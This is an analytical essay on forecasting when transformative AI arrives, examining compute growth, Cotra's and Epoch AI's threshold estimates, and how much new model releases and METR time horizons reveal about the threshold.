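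Each quarter's sales add to the world's stock of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, older chips will make up less and less of the stock, and its growth will approach 2.5-fold. That growth has already begun to slow. In an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, the stock grew 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022, but only about threefold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a more recent figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year.

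Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips partly because the leading companies have taken a larger share of those chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so their share could still grow. Their spending shows no sign of slowing yet. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

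### Cotra's growth assumptions after five years

In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander traces Cotra's late dates to her forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Companies' spending and the price of compute were close to what she had expected. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%.

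| Input | Expected growth per year | Later estimate | Difference in OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold | 0.11 |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.36 |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 0.47 |

Algorithms thus account for about three quarters of the forecast error. Part of the rest comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra's model left out.

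Alexander took the figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which shares many of Cotra's assumptions. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections based on companies' plans, so the later estimates aren't purely measurements. They are also lower than Epoch AI's current figures, which have physical compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, and would make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The expected rate is uncertain too. If we use the long-run average in Cotra's model, about 0.4 OOM a year, the gap between expected and estimated growth widens to 0.63 OOM a year, and algorithms would still account for more than half of it.

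Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a famous classifier from 2012. By 2019 this took about 44 times less compute, and the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise for a narrow benchmark more easily than for a broad, undefined ability. Without this adjustment, her estimate would have been an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, which would have removed less than a third of the error.

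According to Alexander, algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on some tasks as on others, and matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found the simplest gains. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chips or spending, and researchers still dispute its rate.

The growth rate has a large effect on when effective compute reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 10 orders of magnitude (OOM) away, reaching it takes 18 years at 3.6-fold annual growth (0.56 OOM a year) and 9.7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth (1.03 OOM a year).

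After five years at these rates, effective compute is more than 200 times higher than expected, a gap too large for errors in the estimates for individual models to explain. Forecasters could have seen the error sooner, because Epoch AI's nine-month halving time from December 2022 already implied that algorithms were improving 2.5-fold a year. By then, Marius Hobbhahn, one of Cotra's critics, had also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

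Near-term data did correct the error about the trend, but until then it shifted the forecast date as much as a large error about the threshold would have. To make the date the same 8.3 years earlier while keeping Cotra's growth rate, the threshold would have to be 4.6 orders of magnitude lower. That is a big revision, but the lower threshold would still be well within the range Cotra considered possible.

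It is harder to tell whether the threshold was also wrong. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that using only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates. This makes the central estimate look less arbitrary but doesn't check it against anything observed. The growth error is documented, but the error in the date is so far only a difference between Cotra's forecast and what people expect today.

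### Today's growth rate and the rate in 2032

A confidence interval from past data describes the trend over the period the data cover. To apply it to 2032, a forecaster has to assume that whatever drove the trend will continue, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and at the current pace frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once.

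The leading companies can't increase their share of the world's chips indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% and their share rose by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

Chip production in turn depends on investment in AI chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If the total grew at that rate for six more years, it would be 24 times as large, or nearly a quarter of today's world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of the largest companies were on course in June 2026 to be investing more by the third quarter than their operations brought in. They can borrow for a while, but sustaining this growth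 would require AI to make the economy much larger.

The third reason is lead time, the delay between planning a larger project and putting it to use. Companies facing uncertain returns prefer to expand in steps and see how each one pays off before they fund the next. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, because bigger projects need things that take longer to build:

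| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

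The delays accumulate because a late result from one step postpones the steps after it. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

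The estimate is rough. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times might lengthen only half as fast, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors might also learn to judge returns before a project is finished. The argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies devoted more of their chips to training. OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold starting rate, which is some evidence against an early slowdown but weaker evidence about what happens at $300 billion, where companies would need new chip factories.

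Long construction times make the near future easier to predict. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so many of the sites companies will use in 2028 are already under construction. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million H100s by then, so growth will slow unless a site larger than Hyperion opens.

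The forecasts vary more further ahead. In the central scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest training cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and investment then grows by only 20% a year. The cluster costs $30 billion in the cautious scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one, a range of 1.5 OOM. The interval of 4 to 6 for the current growth rate would produce a range of about 0.9 OOM over five years, so whether the trend will last is more uncertain than the current rate.

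How much a slowdown matters depends on the compute threshold. Suppose that from the end of 2026, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, for combined growth of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. If growth in spending then drops to 20% a year at the end of 2030, while chips and algorithms keep improving as before, combined growth falls to 0.73 orders of magnitude a year.

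A forecaster who puts the threshold 3 OOM away expects to reach it in mid-2029, before the slowdown. One who puts it 8 OOM away would expect to reach it in late 2033 without the slowdown and in mid-2035 with it. If algorithmic progress also halved, because companies had less compute for experiments, the mid-2035 date would move to 2037. The two forecasters can agree about every chip sale and data centre up to 2029 and still disagree by at least four years about when the threshold will be reached.

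## What a new model implies about the threshold

When a company releases a new model, forecasters can estimate how much compute went into training it and test what it can do. In a compute-based forecast, an impressive model doesn't imply that transformative AI is close unless its release was more probable under a low threshold than under a high one. Often the release was no more probable under a low threshold, or only slightly more.

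### The argument and its premises

Let x be the logarithm of the new model's effective compute and y its score on some test of capability. The likelihood ratio between two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, is then a product:

P(x, y | θ₁) / P(x, y | θ₂) = [P(x | θ₁) / P(x | θ₂)] × [P(y | x, θ₁) / P(y | x, θ₂)]

The bracket with x alone compares how probable that amount of compute was. The bracket with y compares how probable the score was for a model with that much compute. The argument that a release carries no information about the threshold has three premises:

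1. Both thresholds lie above the new model's effective compute, so neither implies that transformative AI should already exist.
2. The amount of compute is equally probable under both thresholds.
3. Given the compute, the score is equally probable under both thresholds.

If all three hold, both brackets equal 1 and so does the likelihood ratio, however impressive the release.

The premise about compute is nearly true as long as AI contributes little to its own development. Companies that believe the threshold is low may spend more, but that spending is evidence of their beliefs about the threshold.

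The premise about scores is much easier to doubt. If transformative AI is only three orders of magnitude of compute away, today's models might already be better than they would be if it were seven away.

### How today's scores could depend on the threshold

Suppose that models with an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP score 50 points on some test, and that scores rise by 10 points per OOM. This relation between effective compute and capability is a capability curve. To get the threshold θ from it, a forecaster also needs an end level, the score at which a model would reach the milestone. θ is 10^30 FLOP if the end level is 80 and 10^34 FLOP if it is 120.

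Two forecasters who disagree in this way expect the same scores for years. Both predict 60 points at 10^28 and 70 at 10^29, so those scores would support both forecasts equally. Their predictions first differ at 80 points, when one of them expects transformative AI and the other doesn't.

Now suppose both forecasters put the end level at 80 and disagree about the slope. A threshold of 10^30 still requires 10 points per OOM, but 10^34 requires only 4.3. At 10^28, one forecaster expects 60 points and the other about 54. If individual models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about four releases at that level would be enough for ten-to-one odds in favor of one forecaster over the other.

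So whether a release is evidence about θ depends on what the forecasters disagree about. They have already learned a good deal about the slope from earlier models. Forecasters who have seen the same scores are more likely to disagree about the end level, or about whether the curve will bend before reaching it. Later sections cover how well real capability curves constrain either one.

Some models of AI progress have no capability curve. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had been "pretty unsure what the framework would imply for very-near-term progress", because her report compared AI with brains rather than starting from how impressive existing models were. For example, she asked how good a mouse would be at coding if it had been bred over millennia to write code. Without answers to such questions, forecasters can't use her framework to calculate the probability of a score given θ, and have to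 judge the relevance of each release by intuition.

Cotra's 2020 report did include a rough check of this kind. Large models of the time used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought their abilities were broadly in line with that. She argued that existing models should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly if her estimates of the training requirement were ten OOM too low, and as capable as primates or large birds if they were ten OOM too high.

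Here capability does depend on the threshold, which is evidence against very high and very low values. But using this evidence requires judging whether a language model is more sophisticated than a bee, and it is much too coarse to distinguish 10^30 from 10^34.

### How many releases a weak connection requires

Suppose, then, that the next model's expected score is slightly higher if the threshold θ is 10^30 than if it is 10^34. Let the gap δ be 0.3 standard deviations of models' scores around their expected values.

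If the scatter is normally distributed, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one release is

ln LR = δ × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the midpoint between the two predictions. If the true threshold is 10^30, z is δ/2 on average, so the expected value of ln LR is

δ²/2 = 0.3²/2 = 0.045

A release exactly as good as the lower threshold predicts therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that threshold by e^0.045, or 1.05. Even an unusually strong release, two standard deviations above the midpoint, multiplies them by only 1.8.

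The logarithms add across independent releases, so a forecaster who starts from even odds needs about 2.30/0.045 ≈ 51 releases to reach odds of ten to one (ln 10 = 2.30).

That is an average. After 51 releases, there is still a 14% chance that the evidence as a whole favours the wrong threshold. A forecaster would need about 160 releases to have a 90% chance of reaching ten to one.

In the running example, effective compute passes 10^30 in three years. If developers released ten such models a year, a forecaster would have 30 by then, which would support odds of about four to one. The forecaster would therefore find out whether 10^30 was enough for transformative AI before the scores became convincing evidence.

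The required number of releases depends heavily on δ, because the evidence per release grows with the square of δ. Five releases would be enough if the gap were one standard deviation, but it would take about 460 if the gap were 0.1 standard deviations.

### Errors that all releases share

The figure of 51 is based on the assumption that each release is an independent test of the two thresholds. In practice, a forecaster compares every release with the same curve and may be wrong about its shape. If capability rises faster with compute than the forecaster thought, for reasons unrelated to θ, every score will be higher than expected, and a long run of such scores will look like evidence for a low threshold.

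To include this, add an error that is the same for every release, with standard deviation τ in the same units as δ. The average of n scores then has a variance of τ² + 1/n. More releases shrink the 1/n but do nothing to τ². The expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio from all n releases together is

δ² / (2 × (τ² + 1/n))

As n grows, this approaches δ²/2τ², and on average no number of releases can provide more evidence than that. The ceiling is low unless the forecaster knows the shape of the curve very well:

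| Shared error τ | Ceiling δ²/2τ² for δ = 0.3 | Corresponding odds | Independent releases that would give the same odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 90 to 1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 1.05 to 1 | 1 |

With τ = 0.3, the 51 releases that should have produced odds of ten to one produce odds of only 1.5 to one, and another 51 raise them only to 1.6 to one. No number of releases can produce odds of ten to one unless τ is below 0.14, which means the forecaster's doubt about the curve must be less than half the gap between the two predictions.

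The same limit applies wherever sources of information share an error. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Here that number cannot exceed 1/τ². Testing each model on more benchmarks doesn't raise this limit, because the forecaster compares all the scores with expectations that may be wrong in the same direction.

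Statisticians call the difference between a model's output and reality "model discrepancy". Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, examine how it affects attempts to learn a physical quantity by fitting a simulation to data. They point out that people usually do such fitting to improve predictions. Predictions can improve without the forecaster learning θ, because a flexible curve may predict next year's scores very well whatever threshold the forecaster assumes.

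### Structural and practical identifiability

Economists and statisticians faced quantities that data cannot determine long before anyone forecast AI. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, stated the problem in general form. They distinguished the structure that generates the data, including its hidden parts, from the probability distribution of the observable variables. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution. A model identifies a parameter if the parameter has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one.

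Their example is a straight line relating two quantities, each measured with normally distributed error. If the true values also follow a normal distribution, no amount of data reveals the slope, since almost any slope can produce the same pattern of measurements. If the true values follow some other distribution, the data can reveal it. Whether the slope can be found therefore depends on the form of the model rather than the size of the sample.

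In *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), Bellman and Åström introduced that term for systems that researchers can study only through their inputs and outputs, and asked which experiments would be enough to determine what happens inside such a system.

A later distinction is more useful for forecasts. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, separate two ways in which a parameter can escape measurement:

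- A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if changes in other parameters can compensate exactly for a change in it, so that the fit to the data stays the same. More precise measurements of the same kind cannot help. Researchers need a qualitatively new measurement.
- A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the data do have a single best-fitting value, but the fit gets worse so slowly in at least one direction that the confidence interval never ends. Enough additional data of the right kind will eventually close it.

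Raue and colleagues illustrate this with a signalling pathway in cells. Their instruments measured protein concentrations in arbitrary units, so one could double every concentration in the model, adjust the other parameters to match and get exactly the same fit. Four of the model's seven parameters were structurally non-identifiable.

Benchmark scores are arbitrary units too. They show how far one model is ahead of another, but nobody has established the score at which AI becomes transformative. In the example with the 10-point slope, that score and the compute threshold can rise together, from 80 points and 10^30 to 120 points and 10^34, without changing any prediction about existing models. No amount of score data alone can therefore identify the threshold. A qualitatively new measurement would relate scores to the milestone itself, for instance by testing how much of the work of AI research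 a model with a given score can already do.

If scores depend weakly on θ, the threshold is closer to being practically non-identifiable, and estimating it takes more data, for example 51 independent releases. If the releases share error, adding more of the same kind eventually stops helping, although better knowledge of the curve would still help.

A forecaster can always make the threshold identifiable by assuming an end level. Koopmans and Reiersol warned researchers against choosing a model just to identify a parameter they care about. They thought the choice should rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps on simplicity. Assuming an end level turns benchmark scores into a date that looks precise, but all the precision about θ depends on that assumption.

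Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) shows that a Bayesian can always analyse a nonidentified model by giving every parameter a proper prior distribution, but the data will leave the distributions of some quantities unchanged. The end level in the test-score example is one of these quantities. A forecasting model will produce a new distribution over θ after each release, but that distribution will still include whatever the forecaster assumed about the end level.

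### What the absence of transformative AI shows

The absence of transformative AI is one observation that directly constrains the threshold. If the largest training run has reached 10^28 FLOP of effective compute and transformative AI has not arrived, the threshold is above 10^28 FLOP. The forecaster rules out all lower values and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds between any two remaining thresholds do not change, because the absence of transformative AI was certain under both.

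The running example has a bell curve over log₁₀ θ with its centre at 32 and a standard deviation of 3. Once the forecaster deletes everything below 10^27, the median is 10^32.18. When effective compute grows to 10^28 and nothing happens, another 4.6% of the remaining probability disappears and the median rises to 10^32.34. It rises by only 0.16 OOM while effective compute rises by a whole one, so the distance shrinks from 5.18 OOM to 4.34:

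| Effective compute reached without transformative AI | Median threshold | Median distance (OOM) | Chance that the next OOM is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^32.18 | 5.18 | 5% |
| 10^28 | 10^32.34 | 4.34 | 7% |
| 10^30 | 10^32.97 | 2.97 | 16% |
| 10^32 | 10^34.02 | 2.02 | 26% |
| 10^34 | 10^35.43 | 1.43 | 37% |

At 1 OOM a year, the first year without transformative AI makes the median date about two months later, so the remaining wait is about ten months shorter. For a forecaster with this distribution, such a year was by far the most likely outcome, though people sometimes treat it as an embarrassment for those who expect transformative AI soon. Thresholds near 10^30 and 10^34 started out equally probable, and they stay so until effective compute reaches 10^30.

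The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If the chance that the next OOM suffices stays the same however many have already failed, the median distance to the threshold never shrinks, and the expected date moves back a year every year. Failure at lower levels can bring the milestone closer only if the forecaster has some reason to think the probability is concentrated in a particular range, as it is under a bell curve.

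In her 2020 report, Cotra cut more than the thresholds developers had already passed. She removed thresholds up to a few OOM above the largest training run of the time, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, and rescaled the rest. She did this partly because AI had not yet had a massive economic impact, which was also part of her reason for giving the lifetime anchor low weight. This reasoning assumes that a nearby threshold would already have visible effects, so it drops the premise that scores and other signs of capability are independent of θ.

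One reader of the draft thought she had applied that reasoning to one side only. The reader agreed that the recent boom in deep learning was smaller than one might expect if the threshold were one OOM away, but added that it was also a lot bigger than one might expect if the threshold were fifteen OOMs away. The objection seems right in principle. Anyone who lowers the probability of nearby thresholds because AI isn't profitable enough should also ask whether AI is too profitable for the distant ones. The same reader noted that both adjustments should be fairly small in practice, because they rest on armchair guesses about what the years before transformative AI would look like.

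Epoch AI uses a gentler method in its 2023 timeline model. Developers may need time to discover what a given amount of compute makes possible, so a threshold should not drop to zero probability on the day a training run finishes. Epoch AI treats transformative AI as something that arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of training runs. If T is the scale at which one would expect one arrival a year, the probability of seeing nothing after t years at scale C is

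exp(−t × (C/T)^0.3)

The exponent of 0.3 only sets how gradual the cut is. Epoch AI then updated on eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without transformative AI. Under the formula, that history had a probability of about 0.2% if T is 10^23, 22% if it is 10^25, 95% if it is 10^30 and 99.7% if it is 10^34. The update therefore almost rules out the lowest thresholds, but raises the odds of 10^34 relative to 10^30 by a factor of only 1.05.

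An assumption in the same model about how to read the scaling law shifts the centre of the threshold distribution by about two OOM, while eleven years of observation hardly move it. Epoch AI regards its estimate of the threshold as an upper bound, so it moves the whole distribution two sevenths of the way towards 10^25. A threshold of 10^32, for example, becomes 10^30.

### Models that nobody recognises as adequate

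All of these methods assume that people would notice if a model crossed the threshold, but a model could be good enough for some time before companies reorganised their work around it. Developers might also fail to get the best performance from a model they already have.

One reader of the AI Futures Model raised this second possibility about time horizons. METR had originally measured them with basic scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The same model might be able to do much longer tasks with scaffolding that divides a large project into parts and checks each one. The AI Futures Project agreed that the concern was valid, though it said METR had since tried other scaffolding and was somewhat more confident in its measurements.

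Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model past the threshold would initially go unrecognised. In the running example, when effective compute reaches 10^28, the combined probability of the thresholds between 10^27 and 10^28 then falls from 4.6% to 1.4% rather than to zero. The forecaster also has to keep a small probability that effective compute has already reached the threshold and that the remaining delay is in using the model, which more compute would not necessarily shorten.

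### Twelve more orders of magnitude

If releases provide little evidence about thresholds far above their training compute, forecasters can instead consider what developers could build with much more compute. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked readers to imagine that all computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. The largest training runs of 2020 would then have used about 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. A forecaster's probability that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 in this scenario is their probability that θ, with 2020 algorithms, is at most 10^35.

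To make the question concrete, he described five projects that would fit the budget:

| Project | What developers would do with 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a game-playing system the size of a human brain on 30,000 video games, and on predicting text and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a vastly larger language model, then link many copies into organisations and select the ones that work best |
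| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world |
| Skunkworks | Generate and test engineering designs automatically in very detailed simulations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a human brain from a rough scan, and adjust the simulation over many generations until it learns |

Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years. He put the overall probability at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement and unknown problems. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% but otherwise accepted her model should move the median date about ten years earlier, from around 2050 to around 2040.

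The individual projects were described partly so that readers could criticize them. If natural evolution took 10^41 FLOP, as Cotra estimated, Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient. Rohin Shah asked why, if Neuromorph had a good chance, nobody had managed the same with the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons. He estimated that the computation would cost about $3. Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph was the least promising of the five projects, though still more likely than not to succeed, and that worms were probably harder to simulate per neuron than humans.

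Having five projects helps less than it seems to, because they could all fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time, close to Kokotajlo's figure of 99%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance of some common obstacle, such as an ingredient of intelligence that none of these searches would find. The probability of at least one success then falls to about 78%, and adding more projects could never raise it above 80%. Benchmark scores have the same problem of shared error. Kokotajlo wrote that he could hardly articulate a plausible way for all five to fail, and invited others to try. He later suggested that scaling laws might break down.

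Another reader objected that the projects were tailored to twelve OOM and gave no reason to put probability on much smaller numbers, so someone convinced by all five might conclude that the threshold was just below 10^35. The reply was that probability removed from thresholds above 10^35 should go to all the lower ones in proportion to what they had before. This follows from conditional probability if one has learned only that θ is at most 10^35. But a sceptic who finds the projects convincing because they are so enormous has learned more than this upper bound, and would put most of the probability near the top of the range.

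Kokotajlo also wanted people to debate whether a smaller OmegaStar, with six extra OOM, was much less likely to work. He was confident that if six were enough with 2020's ideas, transformative AI would arrive by 2030, and he thought the same was probably true of eight.

Developers have since covered about half of the twelve OOM. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With five years of threefold annual progress in algorithms, that would be equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or six OOM above the runs of 2020. The absence of transformative AI therefore counts against the lower part of the range, subject to the delays discussed above, but it doesn't favour +8 over +12, or +12 over +16.

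### When releases become informative

What we observe in new models will eventually depend on which of two candidate compute thresholds is right. If it is the lower one, then before effective compute reaches it, models should start to do things we would expect only when transformative AI is close, such as carrying out large parts of AI research without supervision. Those precursors should still be years away at that point if the higher threshold is right.

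To see how quickly this can change the evidence, suppose the gap between the predictions of θ = 10^30 and θ = 10^34 doubles with every OOM:

| Effective compute | Gap δ | Independent releases needed for 10 to 1 | Ceiling on the odds with a shared error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0.3 | 51 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10^28 | 0.6 | 13 | 7 to 1 |
| 10^29 | 1.2 | 4 | about 3,000 to 1 |

The doubling is an assumption, but any model in which precursors appear late gives similar results. At 10^27, the shape of the curve is too uncertain for us to learn much about the threshold from releases. At 10^29, a handful of releases would be enough to settle the question, and that uncertainty would hardly matter. Koopmans and Reiersol noted that whether a parameter is identifiable can depend on its true value. Here, we could soon identify a threshold of 10^30, but if the threshold were 10^34, we could only rule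 out 10^30.

All this assumes that transformative AI will have precursors. If AI became transformative abruptly, when researchers found some missing ingredient, models just below the threshold would look much like models far below it, and δ would stay near zero until the end. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she didn't expect such a sudden jump. A forecaster who does expect one should learn very little from the absence of precursors, so they can't treat the presence of precursors as strong support either.

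Forecasters also have to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence about θ. Two people may both expect AI to automate large parts of research before the milestone, but one may place that stage one OOM before it and the other four. They would then learn less about θ from seeing partial automation than either expects, because each could infer a different remaining distance to the milestone.

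A forecaster should therefore expect to learn something about the date from any one year, but perhaps not much. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the data from 2026 should reduce its uncertainty about the time to an Automated Coder. The project replied that in expectation it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily go up. The forecasters would probably be slightly more confident if the milestone came to look nearer or about as far away as before, but they might be less confident if it came to look more distant.

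The first part of the reply follows from probability theory, because a forecaster who updates consistently never expects new data to increase the variance of their forecast. In the simplest version of the running example, with even odds on 10^30 and 10^34 and growth of 1 OOM a year, the date has a standard deviation of 2 years. The forecaster would expect ten independent releases with δ = 0.3 to reduce that to about 1.8 years, or to 1.9 with a shared error of 0.3.

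The second part depends on growth slowing down. The AI Futures Project expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty in OOM covers more time. If growth slows from 1.18 OOM a year to 0.73, as at the end of the previous section, 3 OOM of uncertainty about the threshold goes from covering about 2.5 years to about 4.1. A forecaster can therefore learn something about the threshold from evidence that pushes the milestone past 2030 and still end up with a wider range of dates.

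## Estimating the threshold from scaling laws and task length

A forecaster with a capability curve and an end level can read off the threshold θ, the effective compute at which the curve reaches that level. Measurements cover the curve only up to today's models, so the forecaster has to assume its shape beyond them.

The method therefore replaces one unknown with two, the end level and the shape. Take a straight line that passes through a score of y₀ when the logarithm of effective compute is x₀, and rises by b points per OOM. An end level of y* then gives

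log θ = x₀ + (y* − y₀)/b

The earlier example starts with 50 points at 10^27 FLOP and gains 10 points per OOM, so an error of 15 points in the end level shifts the threshold by 1.5 OOM, however well the forecaster knows the slope. An error in the slope matters more when the end level is far from the data. If the slope beyond the data is 8 points per OOM instead of 10, the threshold for an end level of 80 moves from 10^30 to about 10^30.8 FLOP, while the threshold for an end level of 120 moves from 10^34 to about 10^35.8 FLOP.

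Asking how long a piece of work an AI must be able to finish, instead of how much compute is needed, can still be worthwhile because people can argue about that length concretely, whereas hardly anyone has an intuition about 10^32 FLOP. New measurements can also rule out some shapes for the curve relating compute to length. The Direct Approach uses this method with text length, and the AI Futures Model uses it with task length.

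### The Direct Approach

The Direct Approach asks how much text an expert has to read before telling a model's writing from a human's. It starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022. With the central values that Epoch AI uses, the law is

L = L₀ + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's average prediction error per token. L₀ is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and data.

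The model's loss determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell the model's writing from a human's. The judge computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text if a human wrote it divided by its probability if the model did. When a human did write it, the logarithm of this ratio grows by L − L₀ per token on average, so the judge needs about 2.30/(L − L₀) tokens to reach odds of ten to one. Because real experts use the evidence less efficiently, Epoch AI multiplies this length by a slowdown factor with a median of 53.

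The end level is the length of text over which the model must pass as human. Epoch AI used scientific papers as its reference point, since AI that could write papers as good as real ones would probably be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale.

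If an expert needs 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs about 400, so L − L₀ must be about 0.0058. According to the scaling law, the training run that reaches that value with the least compute has 8 × 10^14 parameters and 1.8 × 10^18 tokens. The formula 6ND then gives about 10^34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

Longer texts are very expensive in this framework. To pass as human over ten times as much text, a model needs a tenth of the excess loss, and that takes 6.5 OOM more compute. Someone who thought 5,600 tokens were enough would lower the threshold from 10^34 to about 10^30. The next table varies one input at a time over a range that Epoch AI considers 68% to 80% likely, and keeps the others at their central values:

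| Input | Where it comes from | Range | Resulting threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for training data | Fit to existing models | 0.33 to 0.23 | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| Required length of text | Poll within Epoch AI | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | 10^27 to 10^41 |
| Slowdown factor | Poll within Epoch AI | 290 to 10 | 10^29 to 10^39 |

Only the scaling law's exponent comes from measurements of models. A modest uncertainty in that exponent still grows to 7 OOM in the threshold estimate, because the law has to be extrapolated 9 OOM beyond the largest training run of 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models trained on internet text, and scientific writing may behave differently.

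Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of its inputs, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can identify a model's writing. Researchers could collect such data with existing models. At the central values, an expert should need about 900 tokens to recognise a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If experts needed 9,000, the slowdown factor would be ten times as large and the estimated threshold 6.5 OOM lower. A fairly cheap experiment could therefore change this estimate a lot, but only for forecasters who accept the rest of the method and expect the factor to stay the same for much better models.

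The result is an upper bound because AI may not need to imitate people to do their work. Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of the current kind remain dominant. It lowers the estimate from 10^34 to about 10^31.4, but the size of that correction is also a judgement. The bound also holds only for a given length of text, so it fails if transformative work requires a model to pass as human over a longer text than the forecaster assumed.

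With all these uncertainties included, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, and its 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2084.

### How METR measures time horizons

The AI Futures Model uses tasks with a definite right answer, so the question of imitation doesn't arise. METR introduced its time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At the time, the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

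The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's probability of success, p, on tasks that take people a time t:

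log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b), so with b = 0.6 it is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model succeeds at about half of its attempts on such tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

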